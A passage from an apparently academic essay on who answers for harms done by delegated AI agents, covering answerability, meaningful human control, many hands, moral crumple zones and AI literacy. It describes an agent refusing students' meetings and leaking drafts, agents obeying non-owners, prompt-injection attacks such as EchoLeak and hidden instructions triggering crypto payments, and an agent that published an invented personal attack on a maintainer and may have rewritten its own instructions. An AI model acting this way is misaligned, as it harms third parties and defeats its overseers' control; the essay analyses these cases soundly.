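Shoemaker could argue more narrowly that the delegator can answer for her precautions, because they reflect her judgement, but not for a leak that got past good precautions, because it does not. The earlier opportunity connects her with a type of harm, not with this particular leak. Kiener has to make that further connection with his causal condition and Gardner's idea that reasons persist. In practice the dispute makes little difference to what she would say, since answering for the leak largely means explaining her precautions, but it makes more difference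 to who may ask. If she answered only for her precautions, the co-author whose paper leaked would have no better claim to an answer than any other co-author with a draft in the same folder. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to side with Kiener.

The reply also avoids a difficulty in the argument that no one is to blame. The verdict in that argument depended on how broadly one described the harm that the group leader should have foreseen. The reply takes its description from her role as a supervisor, which requires her to stay available to her students, whatever threatens to cut them off. She can therefore take precautions, such as checking once a month when she last met each student, without predicting that an agent's refusals will fall mostly on students.

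But the delegator's earlier opportunity to take precautions has to be a real one. If the agent has no settings beyond an on-off switch, her only precaution is to leave it off. If her university requires staff to use it, she may be unable to do even that. Baum and colleagues recognise that employers, funders and regulators shape the limits a delegator can set, but they do not say that she then has less to answer for. On Kiener's reasoning she should, at least for harms that she could have prevented only by taking precautions she was not allowed to take.

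### Control without watching every step

Whether an opportunity is meaningful depends on how much control it gives a person. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded such control without a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she has too little information and too few options to control anything. Even someone whose decisions make a real difference may lack meaningful control if she does not understand what the system can do.

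Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control their actions if the psychological processes behind those actions are their own and respond to moral reasons. They apply it to autonomous systems and derive two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system did must always be traceable to at least one human involved in designing or operating it. Baum and colleagues specify that this human must understand the system's capabilities and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

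A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose the group leader stopped caring whether her students could reach her. If the mail agent would still accept and refuse the same requests, it was never tracking her concern for students, even in weeks when every student happened to get a meeting.

Reasons can also be near to an action or distant from it. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can drive itself or let a person drive. The car may respond perfectly to near reasons, such as a pedestrian ahead or a gap in the next lane, and still fail to track a distant one, such as the owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The mail agent had a near reason for each refusal, but its instructions did not express the distant one, which was the leader's commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues think a delegator can get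 a system to act on distant reasons only by making them explicit in advance. The experiment by Huang and colleagues partly fits this view, since compliance depended heavily on whether the instructions stated the limits. However, a stated limit is easier for an agent to track than a commitment like mentoring, because knowing that mentoring matters seldom determines what to do in a particular case.

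Tracking does not by itself show who should answer. Everyone may have a reason to keep the manuscript confidential, and an agent that responded to that reason would not be tracking any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons behind the group leader's limits bind her through her roles as a member of this institution and a supervisor of these students. They accept that their framework therefore covers only delegations where somebody has such a role. Tracing does not single her out either, because an engineer at the provider might satisfy that condition while the group leader understood almost nothing about the agent. Meaningful human control therefore describes what a delegator needs if her precautions are to be more than nominal, but only the duty explains why she is the one who owes the student an answer.

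Written limits can also create an illusion of control. The group leader may have a two-page policy, a monthly review and a file of revisions, and the agent may behave just as it would have without them. Baum and colleagues cite work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions she did not really control. They admit that nothing in their framework prevents such "oversight theatre", but claim that the framework makes it easier to identify. An outsider can ask whether the limits include reasons or are only a checklist, and whether anyone read the record for patterns.

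The claim is fair but limited, because it assumes that somebody looks. An organisation may also be tempted to give a delegator a policy document and a title and leave her to answer for the system, since she stays answerable whether or not she had real control. The theory offers her some protection. She can truthfully reply that she had no means of control and ask the organisation to answer in turn, but she may find that hard to say to her employer.

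### Who answers when it goes wrong

Baum and colleagues trace failures to particular points between the delegator's intention and the agent's act. The table applies their categories to the manuscript.

| What happened | Type of failure | Who answers | Who is open to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group leader set sound limits and checked them with care, and a draft leaked through an exchange that nothing had led anyone to expect | None | The group leader | No one |
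| She never mentioned unpublished work | Specification failure | The group leader | The group leader, unless she has an excuse |
| She set sound limits but did not look at the sent folder for two months | Inspection failure | The group leader | The group leader, unless she has an excuse |
| She wrote that drafts may go only to co-authors, but the software could store only a list of blocked addresses | Translation failure | The provider and the group leader | The provider, if it was at fault |
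| The limit reached the agent intact and the agent broke it | Compliance failure | The provider and the group leader | The provider, if it was at fault |

The software can also cause an inspection to fail. If the agent's log contains thousands of entries that no human could read, the group leader's failure to find the pattern is largely the provider's doing.

The last two rows of the table depart from Baum and colleagues' first statement that the provider is "the answerable party" when a system fails to follow sound limits. They later say that the delegator and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, which fits their theory better. The group leader still has a duty to protect her co-authors' work even though the software was defective, and she contributed to the leak by putting the agent in charge. Her answer will be short because she can show the limit she wrote and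 the message that broke it, while the provider will have more to explain.

It may be difficult to tell which row a failure belongs to. Suppose the agent was told to "be careful with drafts" and sent one to a friendly professor. The group leader will call this a compliance failure, and the provider will call it a specification failure, because nobody said what careful meant. A record of what the agent received and did would help, but the two sides could still disagree about how much an agent should infer from a vague phrase. Baum and colleagues concede that translation and compliance failures can look like an ordinary malfunction with no clear fault anywhere.

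The table also rests on the assumption that using the agent was reasonable. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which Shapira and colleagues recorded eleven types of failure in deployed agents, including obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information and damaging the systems they ran on. Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents probably do not meet the framework's requirements, and that people should put off using agents for high-risk work until they do. If that is right, "I told it not to" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a delegator who knows that agents sometimes break clear limits takes a risk whenever she relies on such a limit.

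How much risk is acceptable depends on the work. If the group leader's agent matched the 98.7 per cent compliance that Huang and colleagues measured with complete instructions, it would overstep about three times in a day's 240 items. This figure is only an illustration, because test runs and e-mails are not really comparable. Three clumsy replies a day might be tolerable, but three chances a day to leak a patient's records would not be. A doctor who accepted that risk could not put herself in the first row of the table.

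### Luck

Two group leaders give their agents identical instructions, and both forget to mention unpublished work. A stranger asks one agent for a manuscript and gets it, while nobody asks the other. The leaders were equally careless, but only one has an angry co-author. This is again the problem of moral luck, which Williams and the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous.

Baum and colleagues say that their framework changes where luck matters but does not remove it. A delegator now depends on whether the limits she wrote in advance happened to cover the situations that arose, rather than on whether the agent happened to act well in one case. This could make bad luck look like fault, since people who know about a leak easily conclude that the limits must have been inadequate. Baum and colleagues answer that the delegator owes an account however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only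 which reply she can give. If she could not reasonably have foreseen the situation, she has an excuse.

That deals with luck in blame, but luck still decides whether anyone demands an explanation from her, because the second group leader has harmed nobody and so has nobody to answer to. This inequality is easier to accept than unequal punishment, since the unlucky woman has to explain herself rather than be punished. But explaining herself can involve weeks of correspondence and a formal inquiry, and can damage her reputation. Baum and colleagues hold that accepting a share of luck is part of occupying a role. This is reasonable for a professor who chose both the role and the agent, but less so for a junior administrator who chose neither.

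### Other routes to the same conclusion

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on a prior duty to guard against harm. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), grants that automated cars and weapons exercise a kind of agency, but he treats it as part of a collaboration led by humans. He assigns responsibility by looking at who supervises the machine, who can start and stop it, whose preferences it serves and who understands roughly how it works. The group leader meets most of these criteria, since the agent serves her purposes and she can turn it off, even if she has only a loose idea of how it works.

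Nyholm's approach suits machines that somebody actually watches. The group leader supervises her agent only lightly while it works, and the less she supervises it, the less basis Nyholm's account has for holding her responsible. A duty to take precautions does not weaken in this way, because she can fulfil much of it before the agent starts. But Nyholm can explain why the seller of the old bicycle is responsible for her agent without first settling what her role is.

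In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be no human who is blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it because of a special connection between their own agency and the systems they develop. Goetze treats this as vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is in some sense responsible for another's behaviour, and prefers it to legal liability rules and professional codes because it is based on moral norms that people already hold. Goetze also suggests that similar responsibility gaps arise when a car or a pet dog causes harm.

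This argument is about the people who build systems, and does not directly address those who use them. Whether it extends to the group leader depends on what makes the connection special. She did not design the agent, so in that respect she is less closely connected to its conduct than an engineer is. But she chose its purposes, and it writes to her students in her name, which the engineer's other products never do. The comparison with the dog supports extending the argument to her, since people expect the owner to apologise for a bite even though she did not breed the dog.

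A person might also become responsible by choosing to be. David Enoch argued in 2012 that Williams's lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should take responsibility by an act of will. Kiener similarly proposed that, with autonomous weapons, suitably placed people could make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it.

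Kiener now thinks strict answerability removes the objection, because the volunteer already had something to answer for. Her declaration instead gives the others permission to turn to her, when it would otherwise be arbitrary to single out one of many answerable people. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, describes taking responsibility as a neglected normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another, and draws on the way states waive their immunity. The waiver lets a foreign court hear a claim against the state but does not create the claim.

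Understood this way, volunteering to take responsibility is more plausible than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for military commanders, because no one has to pretend that fault has been transferred. But it depends on people coming forward, and those with the most to explain may be the least willing. Enoch says that the driver ought to take responsibility. If so, the driver has a duty to do it before he declares anything, and the voluntary account still relies on a duty he did not choose.

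### Whether an answer is enough

If the group leader's full and honest account shows that no one was at fault, the student may still feel that something is missing. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires a need for responsibility as well as an absence of it. Nobody complains, for example, that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets. He argues that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, it is unclear what further need blame would serve, unless their answers reveal a fault. He expects this practice to support trust and encourage care, but gives no evidence for this. Danaher's evidence about the wish to punish suggests that some victims would stay dissatisfied, but if the group leader did nothing wrong, that wish does not entitle those victims to see her suffer.

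A better complaint is that explanations do not repair anything. The student has lost weeks of supervision, and the co-author may have lost the chance to publish first. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, adding only that it helps victims to have identified parties to claim against. But Gardner's principle also supports a duty to make up for the loss. The parent who missed the trip to the beach ought to take the children the next day, not just explain the traffic. Similarly, the group leader should offer the student extra meetings and ask the recipient to delete the manuscript. She can owe these things without deserving blame, so a defender of strict answerability has no reason to require only an explanation.

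The student must also be able to ask for an explanation. Baum and colleagues note that people affected by an agent need recognised standing and the resources to use it, and that software provides neither. A doctoral student relies on her supervisor for references and perhaps her salary, so she may decide that asking is not worth the risk. A graduate office that could ask on her behalf would help her more than a better log.

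Finally, it matters who replies. The group leader's agent, which drafts and sends routine correspondence, could easily write the student a courteous and accurate apology for the missed meetings. She would then have the facts, but on Kiener's account her supervisor would still owe her a personal answer.

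## The view that responsibility is spread over many parties

The group leader may be answerable for what her mail agent did, but many others helped shape its behavior. One company trained the model and another wrote the harness. The university may have chosen the product and decided which folders it could open, and strangers write the messages it reads. Many philosophers and social scientists therefore hold that responsibility for such a system is spread over many parties. Some fear that it will be divided among so many that nobody is held accountable, while others fear that whoever was closest to the harm will get all the blame.

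### From government offices to software

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common solutions. One is to hold the official at the top responsible for everything beneath her, including acts she could not have known about or stopped. The other is to hold the whole organisation responsible, which treats members who opposed a decision like those who pushed it through. Thompson proposed that each official answer for her own contribution if she made it knowingly and without compulsion. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same if she had refused. A provider makes that excuse if it justifies releasing an unsafe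 agent by saying that its competitors would release one anyway.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which describes four barriers to accountability. She illustrated the barrier of many hands with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors contributed to the overdoses, as did the manufacturer's decision to drop the mechanical safeguards of earlier models and its slow response to the first reports.

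Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of software, so that nobody has to answer for any particular one. People now talk about the "hallucinations" of language models in much the same way. Nissenbaum also described people who use the computer as a scapegoat, such as a clerk who tells a customer that the computer made the mistake. AI agents make this easier because they can produce a fluent apology in the first person. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim the rights of owners over their programs but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do.

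Only one of these barriers depends on how many people are involved. The others are habits of speech and contract terms, which would obstruct accountability even if one programmer had written the whole mail agent.

In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more exactly as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility in a collective setting. Having many contributors is not enough to create the problem, and whether a gap is problematic depends on why people want to assign responsibility. If the co-author of the leaked manuscript wants only compensation, and an insurer pays, it may not matter to her that nobody is to blame. But if she wants to be sure it will not happen again, she needs somebody to have the duty of preventing another leak. If nobody has that duty, the gap is serious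 even when the insurer has paid.

### When both parties fail

A gap in responsibility can appear with only two parties. Suppose the manuscript stays confidential only if the group leader writes a limit against sharing drafts and the provider's software enforces it. A natural way to assign responsibility for a leak is to ask who could have prevented it alone, given what the other party did. If both parties fail, neither could have prevented the leak alone, so neither is responsible by this test.

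| Group leader | Provider | Result | Who could have prevented the leak alone | Who is counterfactually responsible if the provider chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the limit | Enforces limits | No leak | – | – |
| Writes no limit | Enforces limits | Leak | The group leader | The group leader |
| Writes the limit | Does not enforce it | Leak | The provider | No one |
| Writes no limit | Does not enforce limits | Leak | No one | No one |

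In the bottom row, the group leader can truthfully say that a written limit would have made no difference, because the software would have ignored it. The provider can reply that there was no limit to enforce. Each party has its excuse only because the other was also careless.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row.

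The last column of the table uses a stricter test. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call a party counterfactually responsible if the harm occurred and the party could have taken an action that would have prevented it, whatever the others did afterwards. Their main example has two factories on a river, each holding 20 kilograms of a pollutant, where 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, since the other may dump its waste. Nobody is then counterfactually responsible, even if only one factory dumps. The leak has the same structure, so if the group leader and the provider choose at the same time, nobody is responsible under this test in any of the three rows with a leak.

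The result changes if one party chooses first and the other knows the choice. Let *w* be 1 if the group leader writes the limit and *e* be 1 if the provider enforces it, so the draft is safe only when both are 1 (*w* ∧ *e*). Suppose the provider chooses first. After a leak, the group leader is responsible if ∃*w*′ (*w*′ ∧ *e*), that is, if some choice of hers would have kept the draft safe given what the provider had done. This is true whenever the provider enforces limits. The provider is responsible if ∃*e*′ ∀*w*′ (*w*′ ∧ *e*′), that is, if some choice it could have made would have kept the draft safe whatever she then did. This is never true, because she could always have forgotten to write the limit.

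Putting the choices in order removes part of the gap. Jiang and Naumov compare this to traffic rules such as "give way", which settle who decides first and so who is responsible for a collision. The rules work because drivers can see each other. A group leader who cannot tell whether her software enforces limits is in effect choosing at the same time as the provider. The provider could change this by showing, before the agent starts, which limits the software enforces and which it only passes to the model as text.

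Jiang and Naumov deal with the rest of the gap through higher-order responsibility. A party has second-order responsibility if it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any harm. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for it. In the bottom two rows of the table, the provider is in the chair's position, because if it had enforced limits, the group leader would have been responsible for any leak.

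With more parties, there can also be a gap at the second order, which calls for a third order, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* parties acts once, in a fixed order, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, then at least one party is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. For a provider, a university and a group leader, three orders are enough.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A provider that ignores a clearly written limit gets only second-order responsibility, while a user who forgets to write one gets first-order responsibility, though most people would judge the provider at least as harshly. The verdicts also depend on which options one lists. If the group leader could have answered her own mail, she could have guaranteed that the agent leaked nothing, so she becomes counterfactually responsible in every row with a leak, including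 the one in which she did everything right. The test identifies who could have prevented a harm, but deciding who should have prevented it still requires a theory of duties.

The paper's other main result is about how hard it is to check an arrangement for gaps in advance. Ordinary, first-order responsibility leaves no gap if *for every* harmful combination of choices *there is* a party with an action that would have prevented the harm *for every* later response by the others. This condition has three alternating layers, and each further order of responsibility adds two more. Jiang and Naumov prove that, for responsibility up to order *d*, the problem is "Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem with 2*d* + 1 such layers. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no method can solve all problems of this kind quickly. Three parties with one yes-or-no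 choice each produce eight combinations, which a person can check on paper, but thirty such choices produce more than a billion. This is a worst-case result, so a simple arrangement may still be easy to check.

Another option is to hold a group responsible. In the bottom row, the group leader and the provider together form the smallest group that could have prevented the leak. Jiang and Naumov object that group responsibility becomes diffuse and can create a "circle of blame", in which each member points to the next. Their objection is strongest if each member's share of responsibility shrinks as the group grows.

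### The person closest to the accident

Blame can also fall on one person who had little to do with the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this pattern to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation.

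One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought an indicator light meant that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the command to close it. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, the written procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to pass on the lessons of an earlier incident with a similar valve. Summing up the accident as "operator error" is simple, but it leaves out the people who made the error likely.

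A user who reads "I have sent the files to your co-authors" in an agent's closing message is in much the same position as those operators, because the message may show only that the agent issued the command, not that the files were sent. Suppose the university requires a junior administrator to approve each of the mail agent's 240 daily items. She has seconds for each one and cannot change the agent's settings. If a confidential file goes to the wrong person, the university can blame her because her name is on the approval, and it has less reason to fix the software.

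This is a serious objection to any rule that the user must always answer, but it excuses some users more than others. The operators at Three Mile Island could not choose another control panel, but a user who picks an agent for her own convenience, gives it access to everything and turns off its confirmation requests has given up control she could have kept. Elish's argument also applies more directly to blame than to answerability, since an administrator who answered truthfully would point to the people who designed her job.

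### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. The group leader's mail agent might hand all scheduling to a specialised calendar agent, which might use a travel company's agent to book rooms and trains. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how such chains spread harm. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. The paper argues that an AI system's zone covers nearly everything that its safety filters and standing instructions do not forbid. A request that misses the delegator's purpose can therefore pass from one agent to the next, each acting as "an unthinking router".

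Limits can also be lost when one agent hands a task to another. If, for illustration, each hand-over preserved a limit 95% of the time and failures were independent, the limit would survive three hand-overs about 86% of the time and ten hand-overs about 60% of the time. A limit that works for one agent may therefore fail in a chain of agents, even if each hand-over is fairly reliable.

When a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and either question it or ask a human. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested seldom did so, even with a single delegator and no chain. More frequent questions would also take up the delegator's time, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that one person can reliably oversee only a limited number of agents. They suggest matching the precautions to the task. For example, sending an e-mail outside the organisation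 is irreversible, so it needs stricter "liability firebreaks" than drafting one. These are apparently points at which liability stops spreading along the chain.

A chain of delegation can end with a person. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents hire people for physical errands. One advertisement was for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook worries that a person may be hired for one step of a crime and see only that step, which looks harmless. That person is also the easiest to find afterwards, and is an obvious candidate for Elish's crumple zone.

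Chains also create a difficulty for Jiang and Naumov's theorem. The theorem guarantees that some party is responsible at some order, but their formal setting counts anything that makes a choice as a party. If that includes the calendar agent, the theorem may identify it as the responsible party, and nobody can demand reasons from a program the way the student can from her supervisor. To get a useful answer, one must first attribute each program's choices to a person or company, and that attribution is what is in dispute. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), a historical study that compares AI with mythical artificial servants such as the Golem, places responsibility firmly with human actors and institutions. That rules out the program but does not by itself settle which of the humans must answer.

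### Why responsibility need not be divided

Much of the worry about many hands assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that ten people who share it have a tenth each. Robert Nozick rejected this assumption in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Discussing people who incite others to do wrong, he argued that holding one person responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. A speaker who urges a crowd to burn down a house can be fully responsible for the fire, and so can each person who lights a match.

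This view fits answerability even better than guilt, because the provider still has just as much to explain about its software after the group leader has explained her own choices. On this view, the involvement of others does not affect whether a party owes an answer, although it may affect what the answer is.

This also weakens Jiang and Naumov's complaint about group responsibility. A circle of blame helps its members only if each can escape blame by pointing to the next. The group leader gains nothing by pointing to the provider if she still has just as much to explain. The same reply applies to the bottom row of the table. Neither party's failure there was necessary for the leak, but each neglected its duty to protect the draft and can answer for that neglect.

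The reply leaves two practical matters open. One is the order in which people should answer. If five parties are each fully answerable, the student who lost her supervision may have to write to all five, and each can ask her to hear from the others first. She will probably start with her supervisor, whom she knows, but this is also how the nearest human ends up with the blame. Going in the order the parties acted does not help much, because the first may be a model developer that has never heard of her.

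The other is compensation, which, unlike an explanation, is a fixed sum. If the leak costs the co-author €3,000, she should receive €3,000 in total, however many people are responsible. Somebody has to decide who pays, and whether a party that pays the whole amount can recover part of it from the others. Legal systems have rules for this, but the claim that everyone is fully responsible does not favor any particular rule. Equal shares would be simple but would ignore differences in fault. Dividing payment by degree of fault would be fairer, but it requires reconstructing events in detail, which is difficult when many parties are involved.

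### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. The main account is Shambaugh's own *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of his four posts. An outside account that Willison (2026) posted the same day under the same title confirms the outline.

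An account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show that they understand each new piece of code. The account replied with a link to a blog post about him by MJ Rathbun, an agent that ran on OpenClaw, one of the harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by competition, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. An apology post followed.

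The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and the fourth post on The Shamblog quotes their statement. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Between these two denials, the statement as Shambaugh reproduces it includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, and The Decoder also reports that the operator denies commissioning or reading the post. But nobody outside has verified the statement, and the operator had a motive to play down their own part.

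The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also contained instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." OpenClaw's default version of this file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. In terms of the two-party case, the operator had written a vague limit and nothing in the software enforced it.

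Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. To support the first explanation, he notes in the third post on The Shamblog that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The estimates come from the person the attack harmed, though he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation in some detail.

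Who is to blame, and for what, depends heavily on which explanation is true. An operator who ordered the attack did wrong deliberately, while one who ignored the agent was careless. If the agent rewrote its own file to be more aggressive, the developers of OpenClaw have more to explain, because they supplied a default that encourages such changes. But the operator has to answer for the attack under every explanation except the unlikely one that a human posed as the agent, in which case that human has to answer for it. The operator could have required approval for every post or switched the agent off. Switching it off would have worked whatever anyone else did, so the operator meets even Jiang and Naumov's strict test. The operator was not in a moral crumple zone either, because nobody forced them to run the agent or tell it to stop asking, and the agent kept running for six days after the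 attack.

A comment posted from the agent's account disputed this conclusion on the grounds that an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. Shambaugh considers the comment confused. The argument is weak because an operator can shut an agent down far more easily than an employer can dismiss someone. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and by the time of his fourth post the account was no longer active.

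Other parties also bear some responsibility. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing. Each provider can say that it saw only fragments, but whichever model wrote the attack produced more than a thousand hostile words about a named person. GitHub hosted the account and the blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* names OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the alleged developers. It lists two alleged deployers, an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself, so it treats the agent as partly responsible for its own deployment.

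Shambaugh never learned why the agent had kept running, mainly because its operator was anonymous. He could work out what the operator ought to explain, but he could not make an unknown person explain it. He has since called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements.

He had a very different experience with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. Several people and at least one AI system had contributed to that article too. But readers knew who had published it, and within days the site admitted the error and its reporter apologised.

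## The case that people who delegate need a new literacy

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had given it only a vague limit and told it not to ask questions. A more competent operator would have done better, but educators have not agreed on what competence with an AI agent involves. They usually start from a definition of AI literacy that Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. In outline, it describes AI literacy as the ability to evaluate AI, communicate with it and use it as a tool.

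### When the AI acts instead of advising

Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that every major framework since then has built on this definition and inherited three assumptions that agents break. The first is that the user can evaluate what the AI produces before acting on it, but an agent takes a series of actions, most of which she never sees. The second is that she can reverse a bad decision, since advice has no effect until she acts on it, but an agent may already have sent the message, moved the money or deleted the file. The third is that she is in control and the AI only informs her, but with an agent, Nama writes, she becomes "a principal with authority but without visibility".

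These assumptions still partly hold. The group leader can read her mail agent's sent folder, rebook a meeting it refused and change its permissions. But she cannot do any of this between the agent's decision and its effect, which is when a chatbot user does all her evaluating. Nama's argument is most convincing as a point about timing. A delegator has to use her judgement before the agent starts and after it has acted.

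His main examples are attacks. In one, people hid instructions in public social-media posts, and OpenClaw agents that processed the posts made unauthorised cryptocurrency payments. In another, known as EchoLeak, a single malicious e-mail could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. Nama rightly says that the users did nothing wrong by the standards of current AI literacy. Training could not have helped them spot an attack in a channel they never saw, but it might have persuaded them to keep an agent that reads strangers' posts away from their money. The examples therefore support teaching people to limit an agent's access more than teaching them to be vigilant.

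Nama calls the shortfall "agentic literacy debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. He thinks it grows as people get used to granting permissions without reading them, as agents interact with other agents, and as organisations that skipped training find it harder to provide later. The companies that deploy agents create the debt, and the users and the people affected bear the consequences. The paper is conceptual and reports no data. Nama describes his evidence, much of it from related areas such as medical advice and fraud, as illustrative. He gives no way to measure the debt, so the claim that it compounds is a hypothesis.

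He also argues that the gap will be permanent unless the form of teaching changes, because national curricula take five to seven years to update and products change within months. That argument would be decisive if people had to learn each product separately, but much of what a delegator needs to know changes slowly.

### What the current frameworks cover

According to Nama, UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students omits delegation, oversight and accountability for what an agent does. He says the same of two research instruments, the Meta AI Literacy Scale and the AI Literacy Heptagon, and concludes that no existing framework addresses the problem.

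That conclusion is too sweeping. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for primary and secondary schools, devotes one of its four domains to dividing work between people and AI. Pupils learn to decide whether a task needs AI, break it into steps, choose which steps to hand over and monitor the result. At the advanced level, they set checkpoints and reassign steps if the work goes wrong. Rowe's (2026) announcement of the final version, also titled *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, adds that pupils should learn when not to use AI at all. The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), links the framework to the 2029 PISA study, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time, so the framework may influence what many schools teach.

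However, the framework's 19 competences and accompanying classroom activities do not mention AI agents. In the activity on checkpoints, pupils use AI to produce messages or images for a public campaign and pause to compare the results with their goals. The closest thing to an agent is a self-driving car, which pupils see in a set of videos before discussing when a person should override it. The framework therefore only partly matches Nama's six competencies.

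| Nama's competency | Closest match in the OECD/EU framework | What a delegator would still need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation: understanding what authority one grants | Assigning the steps of a task to people or to AI | What the agent may open, send or spend |
| Oversight: monitoring and constraining the agent | Setting checkpoints and adjusting roles | How to check actions that have already taken effect |
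| Accountability attribution: knowing who is responsible for harm | Making decisions about AI that support accountability | Who answers for which part of a failure |
| Attack surface awareness: knowing that others can manipulate the agent | None | That an incoming message may contain commands for the agent |
| Informed consent: knowing when an agent and not a person is acting | Recognising where AI is present | When to tell correspondents that an agent is writing |
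| Calibrated trust: avoiding too much and too little | Accepting, revising or rejecting an output | When to widen or narrow an agent's permissions |

The AI Fluency framework, which the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the AI company Anthropic, lists delegation as the first of four competencies. The others are description (telling the AI what one wants), discernment (judging what it does) and diligence (taking responsibility for how one uses it). The framework also includes a way of using AI called agency, in which people configure a system to work independently. *The AI Agency Shift*, a newsletter essay by mrprompts, who uses the framework, points out that its examples of agency were chatbots, game characters and tutors. mrprompts thinks the four competencies still hold but that agents now go beyond those examples. The Capability Institute's *AI Literacy Competency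 Framework* (2026) adapts the framework for the workplace and expands the four competencies into 24, each with five levels.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Literacy Framework* fits Nama's criticism better. Two of its five areas are writing clear prompts and evaluating outputs, and its definition of AI literacy, quoted in Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026), focuses mainly on generative AI. The framework lists *accountability for outcomes* under responsible use. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) finds a similar gap in professional training, where established computing curricula do not yet specify how graduates should verify and govern the work of autonomous systems.

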